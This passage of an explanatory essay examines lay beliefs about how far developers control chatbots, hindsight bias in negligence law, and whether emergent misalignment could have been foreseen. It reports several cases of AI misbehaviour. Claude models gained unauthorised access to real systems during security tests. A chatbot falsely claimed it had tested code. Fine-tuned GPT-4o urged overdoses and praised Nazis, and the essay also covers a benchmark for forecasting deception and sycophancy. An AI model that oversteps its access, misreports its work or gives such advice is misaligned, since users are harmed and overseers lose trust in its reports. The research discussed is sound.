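The fix for the goblins came too late to reach GPT-5.5, so their return in that model does not show that fixed faults come back in language models. Software companies make the same mistake when they release a version that they split off before a patch. They can usually copy the patch into that version and rebuild it, whereas OpenAI would presumably have had to repeat some of GPT-5.5's training.

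It is also harder to confirm that a fix has worked. Programmers normally add a regression test, which repeats the input that caused the failure and checks the output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) observes that such tests assume a given prompt always produces the same output, which is often untrue even at temperature zero. A run of clean tests only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, as the 3/n rule does. A developer can therefore make a fault much rarer, and have good evidence of this, but cannot confirm that it is gone as a programmer can after correcting a wrong line.

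Lin rejects the idea that fine-tuning is a filter the maker can uninstall like a plug-in, and adds that there is no neutral version underneath, because pretraining already reflects the norms and omissions of its data. But the idea is not completely wrong, since independent groups removed the DeepSeek-R1 weights most associated with censorship and reported that the model's benchmark scores largely held up. Lin concludes that the censorship was a substantial but partly editable part of what the model had learned. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders usually can't tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a separate filter, so they don't know whether the company could change it quickly or would have to retrain the model.

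Experts can hold such views too. Lin identifies six misconceptions, including the ideas that language models are "just autocomplete", that they only repeat memorised text, and that they remember either everything about a user or nothing. Some of these slogans began as specialists' careful comparisons and became folk theories when people repeated them as complete explanations. Lin also finds traces of five of the six in the AI policies of scientific publishers and psychology associations. The exception is the idea of a removable filter, which the policies barely cover. Lin's analysis is conceptual, so it does not measure how many experts hold any of these views or whether experts hold them less often than other people do.

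Whether a developer can make a language model meet a specification depends on what the specification requires. If a reply must follow a fixed data format, the sampling rule can give zero probability to every token that would break the format, which guarantees the form of the reply but not its truth. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for "never misstate company policy", because compliance depends on meaning. Ordinary software could not meet that requirement in free conversation either. It usually seems more dependable partly because its makers give it narrower jobs. A company could make its customer support system as dependable by having it display only approved passages, but it would lose most of what it wanted a chatbot for.

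In the goblin case, OpenAI set out to create a playful, nerdy style and succeeded, though with side effects. This contradicts the claim, sometimes made by people arguing against the software beliefs, that developers can do little except make a model generally better.

### What programmers ask of a chatbot

If these expectations came only from ignorance of computers, people who write code should be less prone to them. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2026) looked for mistaken expectations in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had talked to a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Its settings were public, so the researchers knew it could not open web pages, run code, produce images or remember earlier conversations. A request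 for any of these suggested that the user misunderstood what the chatbot could do.

Researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code, then reviewed candidates by hand. After removing duplicates and conversations in other languages, they had 754, of which 450 contained at least one of eight possible misconceptions. In 221 conversations, the user appeared to expect the chatbot to read a web page or another online source. Users treated it as a calculator in 85, asked it to run code in 84, and wanted an image or other non-text output in 62. The other four kinds accounted for 26 cases, including users typing "clear" on its own, as one might at a command line, apparently to reset the conversation.

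The chatbot often did nothing to correct these expectations. It explicitly said that it could not do something in only about a quarter of the conversations about online sources and 36 per cent of those about running code. When one user asked it to test some code if it could, it replied that the code had been "tested against another website to ensure functionality", which was impossible. Users seem to have given up mistaken expectations sooner when their requests failed visibly. Users at 144 IP addresses expected the chatbot to read online material, and those at 26 of these addresses did so in more than one conversation. Users at 62 addresses asked for an image or other non-text output, and none did so again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that users learn from a missing image but not from an invented summary of a web page, though they add that users whose requests failed visibly may have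 stopped using the service.

The study shows that people using a chatbot for programming often asked for things it could not do. It can't establish whether technical skill protects people from these misconceptions, because the users were anonymous and many may have been beginners. At least 79 of the 450 conversations looked as though they contained coursework. Some users may also have been testing the chatbot, and the requests were not necessarily unreasonable, since in 2023 OpenAI began offering some ChatGPT subscribers a version of GPT-4 that could run Python. The 450 conversations are about 4 per cent of those screened, but this figure doesn't measure how common the misconceptions were, because the screening may have missed some and most users never had occasion to reveal what they believed.

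The study also provides little evidence about beliefs on control. A user who expects a chatbot to open a link has a belief about its features, but may have no view on whether its maker can prevent false answers. The researchers considered looking for surprise at inconsistent answers, which would have tested one of the five software beliefs directly. They dropped the idea because users seldom repeated a prompt, so the logs contained no clear evidence either way.

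### The ordinary software around a model

One objection to this argument is that the five beliefs are not true of ordinary software either. In 1986 the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to two patients at a hospital in Texas. The fault appeared only when an operator edited the settings quickly, and the manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce it until hospital staff had worked out the timing. Large systems with many interacting parts still fail in ways their makers did not foresee. Ordinary software does still differ from language models, because once engineers knew what triggered the Therac-25 fault, they could find it in the code and remove it. Even so, a person can think of a chatbot as software without thinking that its maker has perfect control.

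Much of a chatbot product is also ordinary software. Its filters, permissions, access limits and approval steps are code or settings that programmers can read, test and correct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a test environment run by another company. Anthropic attributed these incidents, and a separate one at the UK AI Security Institute, partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' behaviour, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The misconfiguration is the sort of fault that lay people expect a company to find and fix. Correcting it removes that way of doing harm without changing the models' willingness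 to do it.

Engineers also know how to build dependable systems from undependable parts. If two independent checks each miss one dangerous action in 100, only one in 10,000 gets past both. This calculation fails if the checks tend to miss the same actions, which is a real risk when both are language models trained on similar text. Ordinary components can also fail without reporting an error. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that a command for erasing stored calculations in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, reported success but left the calculations in place. Still, the researchers could tell from the server's own counts that the command had not worked, and could use another method.

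Someone who misunderstands the model may therefore still be right about the product, especially when the failure comes from the product's permissions rather than from the model's text.

### Whether the software picture causes overestimates

None of this evidence establishes that thinking of a chatbot as ordinary software makes people overestimate its maker's control. The Searchlight poll found that most Americans think chatbots retrieve or recite their answers, but it did not measure beliefs about what developers could prevent. O'Brien and colleagues observed requests without varying what users believed, and Lin's taxonomy explains how a misconception could lead to a mistaken judgment without testing whether it does. The causal claim is plausible, but the same misconception could also lead people to underestimate control. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts expected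 a model to act on plain instructions, but blamed failures on the model's limits rather than their own prompts. People who think this way might expect too much of a chatbot at first and then, after seeing it fail, conclude that nobody can do much about it.

An experiment could test the claim by randomly assigning half of the participants to read a short, accurate account of how a language model composes a reply, and the rest to read an unrelated text. All of them would then read about the same chatbot failure and judge separately whether the company could have ruled it out, made it rarer, or kept the chatbot away from that task. If the accurate account made participants less likely to say the company could have ruled the failure out, but left the other two judgments unchanged, then thinking of chatbots as ordinary software would explain why people expect guarantees, but not why they blame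 companies for failing to take available precautions.

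## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of negligence

People usually decide whether a company could have prevented a chatbot's failure after they have heard about the failure. Once people know an outcome, they tend to judge it as more predictable than it was beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias may partly explain why lay people see such failures as preventable. Negligence law requires jurors to set the outcome aside and judge a defendant by what a reasonable person could have known before the harm.

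*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that began this research. Students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the outcome, a different one for each group, so three of them got a false ending. In one sample, students without an ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Students rated the reported outcome as more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students given contradictory endings each found their own more predictable, so they can't all have been right about what the passage implied.

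The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students told that the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution than did students told that the Gurkhas had won. A warning in an old test report could likewise seem more important after a chatbot fails.

Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as if they did not know the ending, or to guess the answers of other students who had not known it. Knowing the ending still raised their estimates, by 9.2 and 8.7 points respectively, not significantly less than before. Guessing other students' answers is the closest of these tasks to a juror's, because a juror also has to reconstruct what somebody else could see.

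Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into memory distortion, in which people misremember their earlier prediction ("I said it would happen"), a sense of inevitability ("it had to happen"), and a sense of foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"). Most people who read about a chatbot's invented refund policy never made a prediction, so memory distortion should matter little. The sense of foreseeability is a belief about what one could have predicted oneself, whereas the legal test is what the defendant could have predicted. But Fischhoff's students attributed their own hindsight to other people, and someone who feels that a failure was obvious will probably expect the company to have foreseen it.

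According to Roese and Vohs, even a surprising outcome can come to seem predictable in hindsight, but only if people find a coherent explanation for it. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models may be an example. It looked bizarre until staff traced it to a reward signal, and that explanation makes it easy to think that someone should have checked the signal earlier. Self-interest also affects these judgments, so a company's account of what it could have foreseen is no more neutral than its critics' account. After a bad outcome, people who were in control tend to claim that they could not have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to claim that they knew it would happen.

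### How large and how reliable the bias is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, r = 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. These results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of those who don't.

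Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. When a chatbot harms someone, that is a real event with a bad outcome, so the average across all studies may overstate the bias in such cases.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of d = 0.60, and two failures. Both failed replications also studied depressive symptoms, so they may share data. After their own null result, Blank and colleagues (2026, quoted by Rubin) concluded that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated". The meta-analyses leave little doubt that the bias exists on average, but it may not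 appear in settings nobody has tested.

### The flood in Duluth

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether the bias affects findings of negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a fictional decision by the city of Duluth. The city had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when the river was usually frozen and carried no traffic. If ice or debris caught under the bridge and began to block the river, an operator could raise the bridge and prevent a flood.

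The foresight group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The hindsight group heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had not hired one. In the first winter, a loose barge and blocks of ice had dammed the river and flooded a bakery, and its owner sued. The same actors played the six witnesses in both versions. One witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge.

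Both groups applied a rule that American courts use for reasonable care, known as the Hand formula after the judge who proposed it. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution whose cost, B, was less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, so hiring the operator was justified if the yearly probability of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent. Participants only had to estimate that probability. The judge told the hindsight group to use the information available when the city made its decision.

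In the foresight group, 6 of 25 participants (24 per cent) would have hired the operator. In the hindsight group, 15 of 26 (57.7 per cent) found the city liable for not doing so. Most of the hindsight group therefore judged the city negligent for making the same choice as three quarters of the foresight group.

A third group heard the trial with instructions meant to remove the bias. At the start, the judge asked them to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, the judge warned them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might not have happened. In this group, 14 of 25 (56.0 per cent) still found the city liable.

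The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The gap between the foresight group and the two trial groups together is 33 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 54. The evidence that the instructions failed is weaker than it looks, because these figures are compatible with a true reduction of almost 30 points. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the students decided alone, that nobody told the trial groups that the plaintiff had to prove the case, and that a trial may encourage people to assign blame in a way that a planning hearing does not.

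They argue that hindsight caused the result because the trial groups also gave higher flood probabilities. But the average estimates were nearly equal among participants who favoured the operator in foresight (15.9 per cent) and those who found the city liable in hindsight (17.8 per cent). Some participants may have reached a verdict first and then chosen a probability above or below 10 per cent to match it. The groups also did not differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that the city should pay for flood damage.

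The experiment gave participants two of the three quantities in the formula. People who judge a chatbot's maker usually have to estimate all three, including how much money a precaution would have cost and how much less useful it would have made the chatbot, so knowing the outcome can influence more of their estimates.

### Therapists and violent patients

*Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (LaBine and LaBine, 1996) offers a closer parallel to a chatbot that harms its user. Under California's 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous must take steps to protect potential victims. The researchers gave 297 local residents descriptions of therapists treating such patients. The patient became violent in one version and did not in another, while a third version gave no outcome.

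Respondents who read that the patient had become violent rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable than the others did, and were more likely to find the therapist negligent. Because one version gave no outcome, the comparison shows that violence made people harsher, and not just that a peaceful ending made them lenient. LaBine and LaBine consider their results consistent with an estimate by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham that knowing an event has occurred may change the decisions of as many as 18 to 27 per cent of observers when the task is unfamiliar. A small average shift can thus reverse many individual verdicts if people start out close to the threshold for finding negligence.

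*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes a Michigan court case that LaBine and LaBine use as an illustration. A patient fatally shot his mother when she tried to stop him firing a shotgun. The only sign of a threat to her was a note from an emergency room visit two years earlier, which recorded that he kept making threats to get money from her. The court still ruled that the danger to her had been foreseeable.

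A chatbot's maker may hold a far longer record than that. After a user comes to harm, anyone with access to the conversations can search them for a message that now looks like a warning. Such searches are bound to matter in negligence claims against AI companies. In these cases, as in the therapist's, the harm comes partly through a person whose behaviour the defendant does not control. The parallel is weaker when it comes to what the defendant can know. A therapist assesses one patient at a time, whereas a chatbot's maker sets rules for millions of users and can measure how often those rules fail. The company may be able to foresee that some users will come to harm, but not which ones.

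### Blame when the odds are known

A bad result can also make a decision look worse even when everyone knows how risky it was. This is outcome bias, which differs from hindsight bias because it does not require a mistake about probability. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey. Participants read about a doctor who went ahead with a heart operation and were told that either 8 or 2 per cent of patients die from it. They rated the decision from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. In a later round, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

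The death made the decision look worse, but on average people still thought it was correct. If a developer published a measured failure rate before releasing a chatbot, critics would be less likely to misremember how risky the release had seemed. Publishing the rate would probably not protect the developer from outcome bias, since the participants in this experiment were also given the odds.

Peters notes that most studies measure the two biases together. The flood experiment probably did too, since any participants who reached a verdict first and then chose a probability to fit it would be showing outcome bias. The severity of the harm can add to the effect. In a study Peters describes, anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient. Their judgments that the care had been appropriate fell by 31 per cent when they read that the injury was permanent rather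 than temporary.

### Whether expertise protects against hindsight

Doctors show hindsight bias as well as outcome bias. In another study that Peters describes, doctors and medical students ranked five possible diagnoses for each of several cases. Among those who did not know the correct diagnosis, 30 per cent ranked it first. Others learned the correct diagnosis in advance and ranked the five as they thought they would have without knowing it. Of this group, 50 per cent ranked the correct diagnosis first.

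Hindsight can bias judges too, even though setting aside inadmissible knowledge is part of their work. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, in which judges who knew that harm had occurred rated it as more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

Roese and Vohs report that the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller hindsight bias, while the 2004 meta-analysis, which defined expertise more tightly, found no relation. They suggest that experts may show less bias where their first forecasts are more accurate, because this leaves less room for hindsight to change them, but conclude that expertise alone offers no general protection.

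If lay people and AI specialists are both prone to hindsight bias, that limits how much of their disagreement it can explain. The bias makes judgments made after a failure differ from those made before it, whoever makes them. Specialists often have no particular failure in mind when they say that nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour, whereas lay people are more likely to be reacting to one in the news. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from when the two groups make their judgments. Kozyrkov, the former Google chief decision scientist who wrote that the Cursor mess could have been avoided, was also judging after the event, though that does not make the judgment wrong.

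### Attempts to reduce the bias

Kamin and Rachlinski review earlier studies in which telling people about hindsight bias, urging them to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers all failed. Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently works better. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, doctors who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less bias but were still somewhat biased. The Duluth judge only asked participants to imagine alternatives, and nobody checked whether they did. Asking for too many alternatives can increase the bias, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may conclude that the actual outcome was the only likely one. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three.

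Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not produce smaller effects than other studies. However, *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports promising results from a "pre-jury instruction".

People may also be better at separating hindsight from foresight when asked for both. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first gave an average probability of 59 per cent with hindsight. When the researchers then asked for a foresight judgment, they lowered it to 49 per cent, a drop as large as the usual bias. Perhaps some people in ordinary hindsight studies report what they believe now because they don't realise the question is about the past. The participants could also have guessed that the researchers expected a lower number the second time. Still, a pollster or a court could easily ask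 separately how likely a failure looks now and how likely it looked at the time.

Courts can also hide some of the outcome by deciding liability before they hear about the damage, though jurors would still know that something had gone wrong. Peters cites a mock-trial study in which defendants won more often when this was done, although the plaintiffs who won received more money. Peters also warns against assuming that real verdicts are as biased as experimental ones. Jurors deliberate together and hear fuller evidence than students in a laboratory, and other tendencies, such as distrust of plaintiffs' motives, favour defendants.

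### The missing experiment on AI

A search in December 2026 found no experiment that tested whether learning of an AI system's later failure changes people's judgments of what its maker should have done. The nearest studies make other comparisons. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors assign fault for harm involving generative AI to the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. Some learn different legal rules for dividing that fault, but all judge a harm that has already happened. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) compares ratings of foresight for an AI and a human, but does not compare judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome.

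The claim that hindsight distorts judgments of AI companies rests on analogy. Researchers have found hindsight bias in judgments about wars, diagnoses, floods and psychiatric patients, and people judging a chatbot's maker also have to set aside what they know about the outcome. We can reasonably infer the direction of the effect, but its size is unknown. It may depend on the type of failure, since Fischhoff found that learning an outcome changed people's estimates of its likelihood most when it had seemed unlikely. Many people already expect chatbots to give inaccurate information, so hindsight may have little effect on their judgments when a chatbot invents a policy. It could have a larger effect when the failure is stranger, provided that someone supplies a convincing explanation.

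It's also possible that the foresight estimates are the mistaken ones. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest there may be a "foresight bias", in which people underrate whatever has not happened yet. Peters adds that researchers had not tested which estimate is usually more accurate. A company eager to launch a product has reasons to be optimistic, so an outsider's harsher estimate after a failure may be more accurate.

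### What a single failure can show

People are often right to change their minds after a failure. Suppose that a product's chance of failing each time someone uses it was equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and that it fails the first time anyone observes it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is the riskier kind is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99

Before the failure, a sensible observer would have put the chance of failure at about 5 per cent, the average of the two rates. Afterwards, the same observer should put the chance of failure on the next use at about 9.9 per cent. Nearly doubling the estimate is learning from the failure. It is hindsight bias to claim that the 9.9 per cent was apparent all along, or to expect the maker to have acted on it.

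The calculation also depends on how the failure came to light. If customers had used the product 10,000 times before a journalist reported one failure, at least one failure was almost certain at either rate, so the report alone would leave the probability of the riskier kind at about 50 per cent. Failures of popular chatbots usually become news this way, so a single striking example is weak evidence of how often a model fails. The number of users who had the same experience would be much stronger evidence.

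Even when a failure shows that a product was risky, it does not show that its maker could have known this beforehand. If the product failed 1 time in 10, 30 independent tests would have had a 96 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure, so a company that ran no such tests could hardly plead ignorance. If it failed one time in a million, 30 tests would almost certainly have found nothing. An outcome can therefore be legitimate evidence of how good a decision was if it exposes a risk that ordinary care would have uncovered. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, courts have no systematic way of deciding when to use outcomes in this way.

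A maker may also know that its product is erratic without knowing what it will do next. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that if models of some kind are known to behave in unexpected ways, erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk, whatever form it takes. This argument doesn't rely on hindsight, because the general knowledge existed before the failure. But it addresses only whether some failure was foreseeable, and negligence also depends on which precautions were worth taking. Anysphere could have known that its support bot would sometimes invent things, though not that it would invent a login policy. It could have told customers that "Sam" was a bot without foreseeing that policy, but a rule specifically against false answers about logging in would have seemed worth writing only to someone who knew that this failure was coming.

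## Whether researchers could have predicted emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow, flawed task and the model then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Before announcing the finding, the researchers who discovered it asked other specialists what they would have expected, which provides a rare check on hindsight bias.

### An accidental discovery

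In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without warning the user. Evans, who leads the research non-profit Truthful AI, described the results to Filan in *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*. When a user mentioned being bored, the fine-tuned model sometimes suggested taking a large number of sleeping pills. When a user asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed Nazis. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) quotes another of its answers: "Humans should be enslaved by AI."

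The model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers picked because they brought out interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of samples. The 6 per cent rate is the better guide to how far the problem spread, because choosing questions after seeing some of the answers tends to inflate the rate.

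Two comparisons narrowed down the cause. When the team trained GPT-4o on secure code instead, the harmful answers almost disappeared. They also mostly disappeared when the code was insecure but the users had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. So insecure code was not enough by itself, and it seemed to matter that the assistant was slipping it to someone who had not asked for it and might use it. In mid-2026 Evans told Qureshi, in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that some bad behaviour can remain in the second case and appear only in certain contexts. The team calls this conditional misalignment.

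Evans's tentative explanation is that the training had to make covertly harmful code more probable, and one way to do that is to make the assistant's whole character more malicious, which also affects its answers on other subjects. The team came to the finding through another project, on whether models can describe their own behaviour, rather than through this theory. The insecure-code model it had trained for that project rated itself as poorly aligned with human values, so Betley asked it some open-ended questions to see whether that was true. Filan, who interviews AI safety researchers, told Evans that "it wouldn't have occurred to me to test for this".

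The test was easy to run once someone thought of it. If 20 per cent of answers are harmful, a sample of 14 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At 6 per cent, it takes 49 answers to reach the same chance. A developer who had trained GPT-4o on this data could have found the problem within minutes, but had no obvious reason to ask a coding model about unrelated topics such as dinner parties.

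### What later studies changed

Nature later published the study as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The researchers write in its supplementary notes that, as far as they know, nobody had predicted this behaviour. By then, other groups had produced the same effect with bad medical, legal and financial advice, so it did not depend on training on code. It also tended to be stronger in more capable models. In the paper's peer review file, Betley cited a misalignment rate of 48 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code.

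Many models do not show the effect, however. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three others did in one. A developer who first tried the data on a small, cheap model would therefore probably have seen nothing wrong, and might then have trained the large one with more confidence.

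Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that proper training practices can avoid the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) is more cautious, noting that early stopping removed the problem in one model but only suppressed its expression in another. Other remedies made the bad behaviour rarer, but it could still reappear in response to particular prompts, some of them harmless.

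The measured rates are also less reliable than they look. The original team had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and counted scores below 30 as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. It adds that specialists still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

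### What researchers expected beforehand

Before releasing the results, the team gave AI researchers, including safety specialists, a long list of possible findings and asked how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real findings with other plausible ones, and the respondents did not know the results. *On Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Evans's summary that the respondents found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

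Hiding the real findings among others was a sensible precaution. If the team had asked about a single strange result, respondents might have guessed that it had happened, since researchers seldom run surveys about experiments that found nothing. Like the students in Fischhoff's experiments who never read an ending, the respondents didn't know the outcome, so it could not influence their answers. Those answers contradict any later claim that the whole field knew this all along.

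The survey is still weak evidence. Evans called it "a little survey" when talking to Qureshi, and his accounts give neither the number of respondents nor their scores. The survey can't show what share of the field was surprised. The team also chose the alternatives, and a finding looks more surprising when listed among dull results than among wild ones.

In another way, the survey probably made emergent misalignment look easier to predict than it was. Respondents only had to judge a result described to them, whereas a developer has to think of it unprompted. The team could list emergent misalignment only because they had already seen it.

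### Claims to have known all along

Many people on Twitter nevertheless called the result obvious. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that emergent misalignment "is not a surprising result to me", because chatbots' personalities already seemed to draw on characters in the pretraining text, but admitted being surprised by how far the effect had spread from bad code alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for many years, wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome".

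Nature's referees also disagreed. One called the jump from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising". Another called the observation novel in a first report, but objected in a second that "it isn't surprising that a narrow dataset can unlearn refusal". This referee cited a 2024 study that found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, and considered emergent misalignment "readily explicable" given such work.

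Betley answered that the referee had confused two different failures. A model that has stopped refusing will help a malicious user on request, whereas an emergently misaligned model gives harmful advice to people who didn't ask for it. The team had tested this by training a version of GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests, and it rarely gave misaligned answers to the neutral questions.

Betley has the stronger argument. Even if the earlier study helps to explain the result, explaining a known result is much easier than predicting it. A coherent explanation can also increase hindsight bias, and here people had several to choose from.

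Some predictions were correct but vague. Colin Fraser, another commentator, wrote "I did predict it and I'm still surprised". According to Mowshowitz, Fraser had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would affect others in unpredictable ways. That is a good reason to test a fine-tuned model on subjects other than the one it was trained on, but it would not have led anyone to expect that a model trained to write insecure Python code would praise Hitler.

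None of this proves that any particular person had hindsight bias, because the survey describes a group. Roon may well have expected something like this result, but only something Roon wrote down beforehand could settle whether that is so.

### Writing predictions down

Companies could keep such records too. Before a release, a developer could list the failures it has considered, give each a probability and date the document. Afterwards, anyone could grade the forecasts with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the failure happened and 0 if it did not:

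Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a company gave each of 20 possible failures a 5 per cent chance, and one of them happened. The forecasts implied one failure in 20, so the score would be a respectable 0.05, even though critics would ask why the company had thought that failure so unlikely. If ten had happened, the score would be 0.45, and the record would show that the company had badly underrated its risks.

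A record like this is useful to both sides, because it can also show that a company expected a failure and released the product anyway. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their forecasts vague or not write any. A more basic limitation is that the list contains only failures somebody thought of. Emergent misalignment probably would not have been on anyone's list at the start of 2025.

### Forecasting failures from training data

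In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can predict such failures before training. Their AlignmentForecastBench, from September 2026, contains over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). Each question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on particular data would make a particular failure significantly more common. The researchers determined the answers by carrying out the fine-tuning.

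They scored the forecasters mainly by AUROC, which measures how well a forecaster ranks cases by risk. Pick at random one case in which the failure emerged and one in which it did not, and let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities that the forecaster gave them. Then

AUROC = P(p₁ > p₀) + ½ P(p₁ = p₀)

A forecaster that guesses scores 0.5 on average, and one that always ranks the first case above the second scores 1.

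| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model predicting the effect of its own fine-tuning | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Open model trained on the benchmark's answers | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Formula combining the four signals | 0.801 |

The four signals are how often the failure emerged in other training runs, how coherently the data push a model towards that failure, how strongly they push it towards misbehaviour of any kind, and how often the model showed the failure before fine-tuning. An AI system produces the second and third signals by reading the data. A logistic regression gives each signal a weight and converts the weighted sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Chen and colleagues set the weights using 12 weaker models and tested the formula on five stronger ones, with training data they had not used to set the weights.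 The test imitates the position of a developer about to train a new model.

The formula relies mostly on the third signal, the general push towards misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues included it because research on emergent misalignment had found that a broadly malicious persona drives the effect. The best forecasting method of 2026 therefore depends on research that followed the unexpected discovery of emergent misalignment in 2025. General knowledge of the phenomenon was apparently not enough. The frontier models' training data presumably included discussions of it, yet when asked directly, the models were little better than chance at identifying which data would cause it.

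Even the best method was right only 69.7 per cent of the time on a test set in which half of the cases led to the failure. In the original test set, only about 22 per cent did. If the method is equally accurate on cases that lead to the failure and cases that don't, about four in ten of its warnings there would be correct. Its Brier score was 0.134 (lower is better), while a forecaster that answered "22 per cent" every time would have scored about 0.17. A developer could reasonably use the method to decide which data to examine more closely, but not to declare the data safe.

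The benchmark also measures only how often models pick the one misaligned option out of four in multiple-choice questions, which is narrower than misbehaviour in real conversations. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspect training examples, the resulting models usually did better on these questions, but an audit of their behaviour in open-ended conversations found no clear benefit. All the fine-tuning sets had about 1,000 examples, and all the failures were of kinds already named.

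All the forecasters were AI systems, so their scores do not show how well an experienced researcher would have done with the same data. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models matched or beat people at similar forecasting tasks. This suggests that people would also find this task hard, but nobody has tested them on it.

Developers with access to a model's internal workings may be able to predict emergent misalignment better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A company that fine-tunes a model through another company's online service can't see these activations, so it may be able to foresee less than a company that trains on the same data and can see them.

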